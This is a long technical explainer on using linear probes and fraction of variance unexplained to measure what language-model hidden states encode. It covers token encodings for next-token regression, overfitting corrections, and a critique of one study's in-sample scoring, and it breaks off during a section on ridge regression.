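# Linear probe scores as measures of information in language model hidden states

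## Hidden states, linear probes and unexplained variance

A linear probe is a linear map that researchers fit to the internal vectors of a neural network to predict something, such as the next word of a text or the number of brackets still open. The network's weights stay fixed. If the map predicts well, researchers usually take this to mean that the vectors contain the target in an easily accessible form. A common score for numerical targets is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 0 for a perfect fit and 1 for a fit no better than always guessing the average.

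### From text to hidden states

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, give the example of "We love Physics.", which the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 splits into four tokens, the last of which is the full stop. The vocabulary of Llama 2 has about 32,000 entries and that of Llama 3 about 128,000. Each entry has a number, its index, which the model uses only to look up a row in a table. That row is the token's embedding, a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width.

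The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector of length d for every token position, called the hidden state, and h(t, ℓ) denotes the hidden state at position t after layer ℓ. In a model that predicts text from left to right, h(t, ℓ) depends only on the tokens up to and including position t, so anything a probe recovers from it about later tokens is a prediction.

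In a transformer, the commonest design, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they started from. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream:

h(t, ℓ) = h(t, 0) + (output of layer 1) + … + (output of layer ℓ)

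Each layer's output stays in the residual stream unless a later layer adds its negative, and "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports hints that some attention heads and neurons do this. So a probe's score for a given feature can fall with depth as well as rise. The paper also points out that the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weight matrices to match would give a model with identical behaviour. If the hidden states rotate, the fitted weights of an ordinary least-squares probe rotate with them and its predictions do not change.

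Most current models rescale the stream before each layer takes it as input. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the d entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. The Llama models use a variant called RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Many theoretical analyses can ignore this step, because everything except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weights. It matters a little more for probing, because the divisor differs between positions and a probe on normalised states can score differently from a probe on raw ones. For models that rescale the stream this way, He and Su normalise the states before probing, using the model's own version of the step.

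In the last step, the readout, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, which gives one number (a logit) per possible next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token i, whose logit is zᵢ, is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j. With a vocabulary of three and logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Apart from the softmax, the readout is a linear map. Elhage and colleagues note that even a model with no layers can learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", so the bare embeddings already contain some information that a next-token probe can use.

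### Fitting a probe by hand

For a numerical target y, a linear probe makes the prediction

ŷ = w·h + b

where w is a list of d weights and b a constant. Least-squares regression picks the w and b that make the sum of squared errors, Σ(y − ŷ)², as small as possible on the data at hand. Two ratios then summarise the fit. With ȳ for the mean of the targets,

FVU = Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

R² = 1 − FVU

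R² is one minus the ratio of the residual sum of squares to the total sum of squares. It is the share of the target's variance that the regression explains.

Suppose the target is the number of open brackets at a position in some computer code. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the model has an unrealistic width of 1, so each hidden state is a single number. The first two columns below show the values at five positions.

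| Hidden state h | Open brackets y | Prediction ŷ | Squared error | Squared distance of y from its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.16 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.2 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.8 | 1.44 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.6 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 3.60 | 10 |

The mean of h is 2 and the mean of y is 3. The weight w is 8 / 10 = 0.8, where 8 is the sum of each h's difference from its mean times the matching y's difference from its mean, and 10 is the sum of the squared differences of h from its mean. Then b = 3 − 0.8 × 2 = 1.4. The FVU is 3.6 / 10 = 0.36, and R² is 0.64. With a real model, w has hundreds or thousands of entries and a computer solves for them together, but the formula for the score is the same.

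An FVU of 0 means that every prediction is exactly right, and an FVU of 1 means that the probe does no better than always predicting the mean. A least-squares fit with a constant term cannot have an FVU above 1 on the data it was fitted to, because it could always match the mean's performance by setting w to zero and b to the mean. FVU can exceed 1, making R² negative despite its name, when the probe is tested on new data or the predictions come from another source. In an example from the documentation of scikit-learn's *r2_score*, a Python function that calculates R², true values of 1, 2, 3 and predictions of 3, 2, 1 give an R² of −3, which is an FVU of 4.

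Both scores are relative to the spread of the target. If the bracket counts had varied more widely, with a total sum of squares of 100, the same errors would have given an FVU of 0.036. A difference in score between two datasets may therefore come entirely from the targets rather than the hidden states. The ratio is undefined if the target is constant.

### Regression scores and classification scores

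Many probing targets are categories, such as parts of speech, and for these the usual probe is a linear classifier. Like a model's own readout, it computes one logit per category with a linear map, then applies a softmax. Two common scores are accuracy and cross-entropy. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the most probable category is the right one. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the right category. In the three-token example above, if the first token is correct, the accuracy is 1 and the cross-entropy is 0.41 (in natural logarithms). A more confident classifier that gave the first token a probability of 0.99 would have the same accuracy but a cross-entropy of 0.01.

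Accuracy has no built-in baseline. *Probing Classifiers*, a survey by Belinkov (2021), gives the example of a score of 87.8, whose meaning depends on whether it is compared with always guessing the most common label, a probe on a randomised version of the same network, or the best result a dedicated system can achieve. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) includes one baseline, a constant guess, but it is easy to beat.

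Regression also treats the target as a quantity. An error of 3 counts nine times as much as an error of 1, whereas a classifier's accuracy counts all wrong answers alike. Some targets allow either method. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) probed for the depth of nested brackets, from 0 to 10, and treated the depths as eleven categories, so mistaking 10 for 9 counted the same as mistaking 10 for 0. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) used ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, for a continuous target, the running log-probability that the model assigned to the text. The choice matters much more for a token's index in the vocabulary. He and Su used regression for that target, and they call the resulting FVU the prediction residual.

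### Where linear probes came from

Belinkov traces probing in language research to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Other groups soon did the same with translation systems and sentence embeddings. The word "probe" and much of the current thinking about the measurement come from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image recognition networks. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once, and they kept the probes' training from influencing the network.

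Alain and Bengio's best-known result concerns ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A linear classifier on the raw input got 99% of validation images wrong. On the outputs of the network's successive blocks, the error fell almost continuously, to 94% after the first block, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. Training does not explicitly require this pattern, since the objective applies only to the final output. Alain and Bengio recognized that the pattern also seems odd in light of information theory, because a later layer cannot contain more information about the image than an earlier one. The error falls because later layers put the information in a form that is easier for a linear classifier to use.

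The same paper reports two smaller experiments. In one, on handwritten digits, the probes' error dropped from 8% to 2% even in an untrained network with random weights, so a good score does not by itself show that a network has learned anything. The other used a deliberately bad network of 128 layers, with a shortcut past the first half. Training succeeded, but the probes showed that the bypassed half carried no useful signal, which was not visible from the training loss alone.

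### Why linear?

A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, will often predict better than a linear one. Alain and Bengio give a first practical reason to use a linear probe anyway. Fitting a linear classifier with cross-entropy is a convex problem, so the fitting can't end in a poor local minimum. The same is true of least squares. The score therefore depends on the hidden states and the data, and hardly at all on chance in the fitting.

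*On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes another concern, that larger probes "learn the task" themselves, which would make a high score uninformative about the network. It adds that larger probes need more training data. Belinkov reports the opposite argument from Pimentel and colleagues, that anyone who wants to know how much information the hidden states contain should use the most powerful probe available. The two sides are to some extent measuring different things, since Pimentel and colleagues are interested in total information and the other side in information that is easy to extract.

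Linear probes also suit the structure of the networks. Layers take their input from the residual stream through linear maps, so the next layer could pick up in a single step any feature that a linear probe can extract. This leads to the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent features as directions in the space of hidden states. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the hypothesis the form that most later work cites. In this form, the hidden state is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where xᵢ is the strength of feature i and Wᵢ is a fixed direction. An older example is word embeddings in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". If only a few features are active at a time, a model can represent many more features than it has dimensions, with some interference among them. This arrangement is called superposition.

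*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that a model can store features as directions that a linear probe cannot cleanly recover. The paper separates linear representation, where the hidden state is a weighted sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, where a linear probe can read each feature back to within a small error. With m possible features and at most k active at once, a non-linear decoder can recover them from a hidden state with a width of order k log(m/k), but a linear probe needs a width that grows nearly as k². Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the required width for the non-linear decoder and roughly quadruples it for the linear probe. At widths between these two requirements, a linear probe can fail to recover features cleanly.

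The same analysis explains why a probe's weights need not point along the feature's own direction. If a hidden state of width 2 stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), the weights (1, −1) isolate "cat" because their dot product is 1 with the first direction and 0 with the second. A probe's weights need to be close to orthogonal to the directions of the *other* features.

Researchers have not settled what the linear representation hypothesis says or how far it is true. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds no consensus on the correct formulation, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it a family of hypotheses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are linear, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version looks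 false, since days of the week, for example, lie on a circle in the hidden states of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Recent work such as *How to track your tangent space* (2026) therefore models hidden states as sums of pieces, some of them straight lines and others curved.

The circle is a good test of what the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures. If the seven days are equally spaced on a circle, the best linear fit of the day's number, 1 to 7, from the two coordinates has an FVU of 0.34, even though the position on the circle determines the day exactly. If the targets are the coordinates themselves, the FVU is 0.

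### What the score is for

Researchers mostly use these scores to track a quantity through the layers, as Alain and Bengio did. They fit a separate probe after each layer, keeping the target and data fixed, and plot the scores against depth. Hangfeng He and Weijie Su do this with the next token as the target.

He and Su found that, within each of three model series, larger models had a lower next-token FVU at both the first and last layers. Larger models usually also have wider hidden states, which gives the probe more weights to fit, so the lower FVU does not necessarily mean that their representations are better.

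The remaining use is to test whether a feature is present at all. A high score is easier to interpret than a low one. A low score may mean that the feature is absent, that it is not linearly accessible, or that the researcher has described it in the wrong terms. Lee and colleagues describe how Nanda and colleagues probed a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that predicted whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the probes instead predicted whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%.

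## Turning a token into a regression target

The bracket count in the earlier worked example was a number to begin with. A token is a category, and there is no sense in which "cat" is larger than "the". To run a least-squares regression on the next token, researchers first have to choose a code, which gives each token i a number or a vector c(i). If y is the token that actually follows and ĉ = Wh + b is the probe's prediction, then

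FVU = Σ‖c(y) − ĉ‖² / Σ‖c(y) − c̄‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and c̄ is the average code in the data. The same hidden states and the same text can give very different scores under different codes.

### The index as a single number

The simplest code is the token's index in the vocabulary, c(i) = i, which He and Su use for their prediction residual (PR). The probe then has only d weights and a constant, regardless of the vocabulary's size.

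Suppose a hidden state is a single number that takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and that each value is always followed by its own token (A, B, C or D). The hidden state fully determines the next token. The table shows the best linear fit under three ways of numbering the tokens.

| Indices of A, B, C, D | Best fit | Residual sum of squares | Total sum of squares | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
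| 1, 2, 3, 4 | h + 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1, 4, 2, 3 | 0.4h + 1.9 | 4.2 | 5 | 0.84 |
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The hidden states contain the same information in all three rows. In the last row, the regression does no better than guessing the mean, even though the hidden state fully determines the next token. The average FVU over all 24 possible numberings is 0.67. So a low index FVU on new data is evidence that the hidden states contain information about the next token, but a high one is weak evidence that they lack it.

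Developers sometimes renumber real vocabularies. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) describes a tokenizer for Indian languages that numbers its tokens from most to least frequent, and notes that this ordering does not affect how the tokenizer splits text. The ordering could still change an index probe's score a great deal.

The index code also gives some tokens far more weight than others. If 90% of the tokens in a text had index 1,000 and 10% had index 50,000, the high-index tokens would account for 90% of the total variance, because they lie nine times as far from the mean as the others. In real text, a probe could therefore score fairly well by detecting when a high-index token is likely, even if it couldn't tell any two common words apart.

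### Where the indices come from

Most language models use a vocabulary built by byte pair encoding (BPE). *What changes when you randomly choose BPE merge operations?* (2023) describes the standard algorithm. The algorithm splits a large collection of text into single characters and counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs. It then merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever that pair appears, and repeats the count and merge until it reaches a chosen number of merges. Merges do not cross word boundaries. The new symbols usually receive indices in the order the algorithm creates them.

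A small example is a text that contains "the" six times, "hen" three times and "then" twice. The letters t, h, e and n have indices 1 to 4, and BPE adds four tokens.

| Index | New token | Count of the pair when merged | Uses in the finished text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | he | 11 | 0 |
| 6 | the | 8 | 6 |
| 7 | hen | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | then | 2 | 2 |

The counts in the third column never rise, because a merge never adds occurrences of an existing pair, and any new pair contains the new symbol, so it cannot be more common than that symbol. Low indices therefore tend to belong to frequent tokens. The token "he" is an exception, since it came first but later merges absorbed all its uses.

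The tendency also holds in realistic vocabularies. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, trained tokenizers with 80,000 to 200,000 tokens on web pages and found that a token's frequency falls roughly as a power of its index. They fitted this relationship only above index 9,782, which excludes many of the most common words. The order is much looser at low indices. Kalcher (2026), in *Frequency-Ordered Tokenization for Better Text Compression*, tokenized 100 MB of Wikipedia with an OpenAI vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens and found that only 13.6% of the tokens in the text had an index below 128, compared with 45.7% after renumbering the vocabulary by frequency. Shivendu (2026) writes in *Token-Native Storage* that a common token can have an index of 40,000 and a rare one an index of 400.

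*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) reports that Llama 3's first 100,000 merges come directly from GPT-3.5. Llama 3's own merges follow, so its token indices do not form a single frequency ranking. In the Llama 2 vocabulary, most single characters come after the merged tokens, so the comma and the full stop have some of the highest indices.

### Does an index probe measure frequency?

If tokens with low indices tend to be frequent, an index probe may partly measure how common the predicted token is rather than which token it is. This would also require hidden states to encode the predicted token's frequency linearly, and there is good evidence that they do.

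*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examined the last layer of eight models. In each model, between 4 and 36 dimensions, out of several thousand, had extreme values on at least half of 50,000 Wikipedia passages. The values of many of these dimensions rise or fall with the corpus frequency of the token that the model predicts. Setting all 36 to zero in Pythia-12B, an open model, lowered its accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. Three of the eight models often deviated from this pattern. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports a related mechanism, in which individual neurons move a model's output towards or away from the overall distribution of token frequencies.

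These findings make it likely that frequency contributes to index scores, but this is an inference, because Macocco and colleagues did not regress token indices and Tong and colleagues did not probe hidden states. He and Su propose that BPE indices "might capture structural information beyond simple classification metrics", and the pattern they report becomes less clear when they shuffle the vocabulary. Shuffling would have this effect whether the useful structure is frequency or something else. A better test would be to shuffle indices only among tokens of similar frequency. If the scores barely changed, frequency would be the likely explanation.

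### One-hot vectors

A one-hot code avoids the arbitrary order. For a vocabulary of V tokens, c(i) is a vector of V entries, with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. The regression makes V separate predictions, one for each token. Renumbering the vocabulary only rearranges the entries, so the score stays the same.

Let Σ_h be the covariance matrix of the hidden states, Σ_y that of the one-hot targets, and Σ_hy the d × V matrix of covariances between the two, with Σ_yh as its transpose. The least-squares prediction is

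ŷ = ȳ + Σ_yh Σ_h⁻¹ (h − h̄)

The covariance matrix of these predictions is Σ_yh Σ_h⁻¹ Σ_h Σ_h⁻¹ Σ_hy, which simplifies to Σ_yh Σ_h⁻¹ Σ_hy. Its diagonal holds the explained variance for each token. The trace, written tr, adds up the diagonal, so

R² = tr(Σ_yh Σ_h⁻¹ Σ_hy) / tr(Σ_y)

If token i makes up a share pᵢ of the text, the variance of its entry is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The denominator is therefore 1 − Σpᵢ², a quantity that statisticians know as the Gini impurity. *Word2Vec is a special case of Kernel Correspondence Analysis* (2016) reaches the same link between one-hot vectors and the Gini index by writing variance as a sum of differences between pairs of data points. With Rᵢ² for the R² of token i's own regression, the score becomes a weighted average:

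R² = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)Rᵢ² / Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

For rare tokens, the weight is almost exactly pᵢ. A token that makes up 5% of the text has a weight of 0.0475, and one that occurs once in 100,000 tokens has a weight of 0.00001. Kalcher's Wikipedia sample contains 71,161 different tokens. Under Zipf's law, the r-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/r. If the sample follows this law, the 128 most common tokens account for about 46% of the text and almost the same share of the one-hot variance.

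The limited width of the hidden states also favours frequent tokens. The output of a linear map from d numbers can vary in at most d independent directions, while the one-hot targets vary in V − 1 directions. At best, d directions can capture roughly the share of the variance that belongs to the d most common tokens. Under the same Zipf's law assumption, a linear probe on a hidden state of width 4,096 cannot bring the one-hot FVU below about 0.25, even if the hidden state determines the next token exactly.

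The four-token example shows this limit. The hidden state has one dimension and the targets vary in three, so the one-hot FVU is 2/3, the same as the average over all 24 numberings. Some statistical measures don't have the linear restriction. *An association measure for mixed-type variables* (2026) uses the proportional reduction in Gini impurity from observing a numerical variable, which would be 100% in this example.

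### Embeddings and unembeddings

A third option is to use a vector that the model already has for each token, either its input embedding or its unembedding vector (its row in the readout matrix). *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) writes the unembedding vector of token y as g(y) and the final hidden state as f(x), so the token's logit is f(x)·g(y). Using c(i) = g(i) reduces the target from V entries to d. It also gives some wrong predictions a smaller error than others. If "cat" and "cats" have similar vectors, predicting one when the other follows gives a small error, whereas one-hot vectors are all equally far apart.

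The drawback is that the distances depend on the particular model. Hong (2026) proves in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* that an invertible linear change to the hidden states leaves every token probability the same if the unembedding changes to match. Such a change can still alter the squared errors between vectors. If the unembedding vectors become ten times longer in one direction, errors in that direction count a hundred times as much, so two models with identical behaviour can have different FVUs. The code isn't fully independent of token frequency either, since Macocco and colleagues found that some dimensions of the unembedding vectors also correlate with it.

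### The model's own logits

The target can also be the model's prediction instead of the token that follows. Then c is the vector of V logits that the model computes at that position. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained linear maps on GPT-J-6B, which has a width of 4,096 and 50,400 output logits. One map predicted the logits directly, while another predicted the final hidden state, which the model's own readout then converted to logits. The two were about equally accurate.

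With least squares, a single fit covers both targets, the normalised final state and the logits. The logits are a linear function of that state, so applying the readout to the best linear prediction of the state gives the best linear prediction of the logits. For the same reason, a probe on the normalised final state has an FVU of 0 for the logits. A low FVU at an earlier layer means that a linear map from that layer already comes close to the model's final prediction, which may itself be wrong.

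Squared error suits logits poorly. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but moves the target, so it makes sense to subtract the average logit first. More seriously, the regression gives no extra weight to tokens that have a real chance of coming next, so an error of 1 in any logit contributes the same squared error. In the earlier example with logits 2, 1 and 0, lowering the first logit to 1 reduces that token's probability from 0.67 to 0.42, while raising the logit of a hypothetical fourth token from −10 to −9 would add less than 0.00001 to its probability.

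*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) avoids this problem by training a linear map so that the probability distribution decoded from the map's output matches the model's.

### A linear classifier

The last option keeps the token as a category. A linear classifier predicts

p(i | h) = softmax(Wh + b)ᵢ

and training minimises the cross-entropy. The map inside the softmax has the same form as in a one-hot regression, but the loss does not require its outputs to equal 0 or 1. The right token only needs a higher logit than the others.

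That makes a large difference in the four-token example. If the tokens are numbered k = 0, 1, 2, 3 in the order of their hidden states, and token k gets the logit s(kh − k²/2) for a positive constant s, then each logit is linear in h and the highest one belongs to k = h. The classifier always predicts the right token, and its cross-entropy approaches 0 as s grows. One-hot regression from the same hidden state leaves two-thirds of the variance unexplained.

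*Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses classifiers of this kind, trained on text from 1,000 sequences, to predict tokens at various distances ahead. It compares them with a unigram model, which always predicts tokens according to their overall frequencies. The unigram model has the same role as the mean in an FVU, and a probe that beats it has learned more than which tokens are common.

The main drawback is the size of W, which has about 206 million weights at GPT-J's dimensions, compared with 4,096 for an index probe. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes a smaller design for Google's Gemma. It trains only a linear map between hidden states, using the usual language modelling loss, and passes the map's output through the model's frozen readout. At GPT-J's width, this map would have about 17 million weights.

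### Why a perfect predictor does not reach zero

Text is partly unpredictable. After "She picked up the", many continuations are reasonable, and even if we knew the exact probability of each, we could not be sure which one a given writer chose. Macocco and colleagues' eight models correctly predicted the first token of the next word 43–52% of the time. Better models could avoid some of these errors, but not all of them.

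For any numerical code, the total variance splits into two parts:

Var(c(y)) = Var(E[c(y) | context]) + E[Var(c(y) | context)]

The best possible prediction under squared error is the mean code given the context, E[c(y) | context]. This accounts for the first part and leaves the second, so the lowest possible FVU is

E[Var(c(y) | context)] / Var(c(y))

Suppose two tokens are equally likely in some context and have indices 100 and 20,100. The best prediction under squared error is their mean, 10,100, which is probably the index of some unrelated token, and the squared error is 100 million whichever token follows. If the indices were 100 and 102, the squared error would be 1. The lowest achievable error therefore depends on how the tokens are numbered as well as on the text.

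For one-hot targets the floor does not depend on the numbering. If πᵢ is the true probability of token i in a given context, the floor is

(1 − E[Σπᵢ²]) / (1 − Σpᵢ²)

If every context left two equally likely tokens, the numerator would be 0.5, and with a typical denominator of about 0.99 the floor would be just over 0.5. A linear probe will usually stay above this floor because a model's probabilities are an exponential rather than linear function of its final hidden state, and because the hidden state's width also limits the probe.

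Cross-entropy also has a floor, the average entropy of the next token given the preceding text. Hong shows that no readout from a hidden state of any width can achieve a lower cross-entropy. Regression with the model's own logits as targets has no such floor, because the preceding text fully determines them.

An FVU of 0.9 for the next token's index could thus be close to the best possible score or far from it. One rough estimate of the best possible score is the FVU when the prediction at each position is the average index, Σ pᵢ i, under the model's output probabilities.

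### Which code to use

A linear classifier is the best choice for most questions about how much a layer reveals about the next token. Its score does not depend on how the tokens are numbered, and its softmax allows for more than one plausible continuation. However, it needs a lot of data, and its score should be reported with the unigram baseline.

One-hot regression is a reasonable substitute when there are many layers to compare, because a formula gives the solution directly. It mainly measures how well the hidden states predict common tokens, so it is a poor choice for studying names or technical terms. Embedding and unembedding targets are useful when predicting a similar token should earn partial credit. They work best for comparisons within a single model, because distances between tokens differ across models. A model's logits are the natural target for finding how early its hidden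 states predict its final output, preferably with a loss that compares probabilities.

The index is practical to compute with a few thousand tokens of text. For a fixed model and text, it can show that something about the next token becomes easier to predict linearly from one layer to the next. But it is a poor measure of how much information the hidden states contain about which token comes next, and comparisons between models with different vocabularies are especially doubtful. Anyone who uses the index should repeat the fit with several random numberings of the tokens, which takes little compute, to see how much of the score comes from the order of the vocabulary.

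## Fitting the probe and computing the score

After choosing how to encode the target, researchers choose the text, the fitting method and the data on which they measure the errors. The amount of data matters a great deal because a linear probe on a wide model has thousands of weights, and with too few examples it can fit targets unrelated to the hidden states.

### Collecting and splitting the data

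The researcher runs the model over the text once and saves the hidden states after each layer. For a next-token probe, the researcher pairs h(t, ℓ) with the token at position t + 1 and drops the last position because nothing follows it, so a document of 512 tokens gives 511 pairs. At a width of 5,120 and four bytes per number, 50,000 hidden states take about 1 GB per layer. The researcher can fit least squares without loading them all at once, because the solution depends only on means, variances and covariances, which a program can accumulate batch by batch.

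The next step is to divide the pairs into a training set, for fitting the probe, and a test set, for scoring it. Splitting the tokens at random is risky because hidden states from the same document resemble each other. Suppose the target is the year of publication for each of 100 documents. If the hidden states contain enough information to identify the document, a probe with thousands of weights can give each document its own prediction. It will then do very well on other tokens from the same documents but fail on new documents. Assigning each whole document to one set avoids this.

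The problem is probably worse in deeper layers. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured the similarity between hidden states at different positions in the same text. In all five models, the similarity tended to increase with depth. In the deepest layers, it hardly fell with the distance between positions, because all positions in a text shared a common component. Splitting tokens at random between training and test sets could therefore make a document-level feature seem to become clearer with depth when only the document's identity becomes clearer.

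When speaker identity is one of the features, every speaker in the test set should also appear in the training set, since a probe cannot estimate the effect of a speaker who appears only in the test set. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) fitted encoding probes, which predict hidden states from features, and included speaker identity as a feature. They used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, with the same mix of speakers in both parts. To limit near-duplicates, they took at most 10 tokens of text or 15 frames of audio from each utterance. They repeated the analysis on two of the models with ten more random seeds to check how much the choice of tokens and frames mattered. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean differences in FVU were less than 0.002 wide.

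Held-out data don't help if they repeat the training data. Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a model with a width of 768 on an artificial language with 32 symbols, in which only 256 two-symbol beginnings are possible. The model therefore has fewer distinct hidden states at the second position than dimensions. A linear probe could read any property of those beginnings even from a layer with random weights, and it would still succeed on new sentences because they begin in the same 256 ways. The number of different inputs matters more than the size of the dataset, since a large dataset can contain few different inputs.

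### Why the fitting data flatter the probe

Suppose the targets are pure noise. After subtracting their mean, the n target values form a vector that can point in n − 1 independent directions. By adjusting its d weights, the probe can match any vector within a d-dimensional part of that space. If the targets have no relation to the hidden states, the target vector is no more likely to point in one direction than another, and on average the probe captures a share d/(n − 1) of its squared length. So, for n > d,

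expected R² = d / (n − 1)

In the bracket example, with five positions and a width of 1, a useless probe would have an average R² of 0.25. With 5,121 examples and a width of 5,120, it would fit any targets perfectly. A few thousand tokens are therefore enough only for a narrow model.

On new data, the weights that matched the noise produce extra errors. Let F be the FVU of the best possible linear probe, the one that a researcher would find with unlimited data. Then, approximately,

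FVU on the fitting data ≈ F × (n − d)/n

FVU on new data ≈ F × n/(n − d)

These formulas assume that the scatter around the best linear fit is similar throughout the data and that no extreme values dominate the hidden states. F is 1 for a useless probe.

| Examples per dimension (n/d) | Useless probe's FVU on the fitting data | Useless probe's FVU on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
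| 10 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

Adjusted R² is the usual correction when there is no test set:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1)/(n − d − 1)

The adjustment lowers the bracket example's R² from 0.64 to 0.52. A useless probe has an adjusted R² of 0 on average. Adjusted R² estimates 1 − F, so it is usually higher than the score the fitted probe would get on new data. It also cannot correct for similarity between tokens from the same document, because the formula treats every token as independent.

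Another check is to change n. Cagnetta and Acevedo used a regression to predict hidden states from the artificial language's variables, and they expected the share of variance due to noise to be inversely proportional to the number of sentences. They quadrupled the number of sentences from 2¹⁶ to 2¹⁸ and kept only results that changed by less than a factor of 2, since a result due only to noise would have fallen by a factor of 4.

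### The case of Llama 2 13B

He and Su define their prediction residual on the same pairs they use for the least-squares fit, which implies an in-sample score. Their description of the experiments mentions no held-out data, but they leave the full details to their public code. If that code scores the probe on separate text, only the held-out figures below apply.

For Llama 2 13B, which has a width of 5,120, they used 100 texts from peS2o, a collection of scientific papers, and cut them at 512 tokens. That gives at most 100 × 511 = 51,100 pairs, or about ten per dimension. The expected R² of a useless probe is

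5,120 / 51,099 = 0.10

so its FVU on the fitting data would be about 0.90. If the noise is roughly normal, this figure would vary by only about 0.002 from one random set of targets to another. On new text, the same probe would have an FVU of about 51,100 / 45,980 = 1.11. Texts shorter than 512 tokens would make n smaller and widen the gap.

The correction is also sizeable for a probe that does find information. An FVU of 0.70 on these pairs would correspond to about 0.78 after the adjustment, and to about 0.86 on new text. Reducing the inflation to 1% would take about 100 pairs per dimension, or roughly 1,000 texts of this length.

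This doesn't by itself undermine a comparison between layers. All layers of a model have the same width, and the researcher uses the same text for each, so the factor (n − d)/n is the same throughout. Taking logarithms turns it into a constant:

log FVU(ℓ) ≈ log F(ℓ) + log((n − d)/n)

The constant lowers the whole curve without changing its slope, so in-sample scoring can't explain why the FVU falls from layer to layer or how fast it falls. A layer whose hidden states span fewer than d directions would be an exception, because the probe has fewer usable weights there.

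Comparisons between models of different widths are less reliable. With 51,100 pairs, a useless probe would have an FVU of 0.985 at a width of 768 and 0.90 at a width of 5,120. The number of pairs also has to stay comparable, so when He and Su tested models trained to fill in masked tokens, which make up only 15% of the text, they used seven times as much text.

### Barely more examples than dimensions

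Overfitting can make a probe's held-out score very poor. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the model sequences of numbers in which the differences between neighbours eventually repeat. They used ordinary least squares to predict one of these differences from the hidden state at the 27th token. The hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, and they used 4,500 examples for training and 500 for testing. At these sizes, a useless probe would have an R² of about 0.91 on the training data and an FVU of about 11 on the test data, which is an R² of −10.

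Chowdhury and colleagues report scores on the test data, so their positive results are, if anything, too low. The held-out R² rose above 0.8 after layer 7. An FVU of 0.2 that includes a penalty factor of 11 suggests that the best linear probe would have an FVU of about 0.02.

Their negative results are harder to interpret. As a control, they tried to predict the same difference from the 57th token, got an R² below zero, and concluded that there was no meaningful linear relationship. But with 4,500 examples and 4,096 dimensions, the held-out R² should be negative whenever the best possible R² is below about 0.91, so even a fairly strong relationship could produce this result. More training examples would settle the question, and a penalty on large weights might too.

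### Ridge regression and cross-validation

Ridge regression adds such a penalty. It picks the weights that minimise

Σ(y − ŷ)² + α‖w‖²

where α is a positive number that the researcher chooses. With α at zero, this is ordinary least squares. As α grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the predictions move towards the mean of the targets.

The shrinkage is uneven. Along each principal direction of the hidden states (the directions that principal component analysis finds), ridge multiplies the least-squares weight by

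s² / (s² + α)

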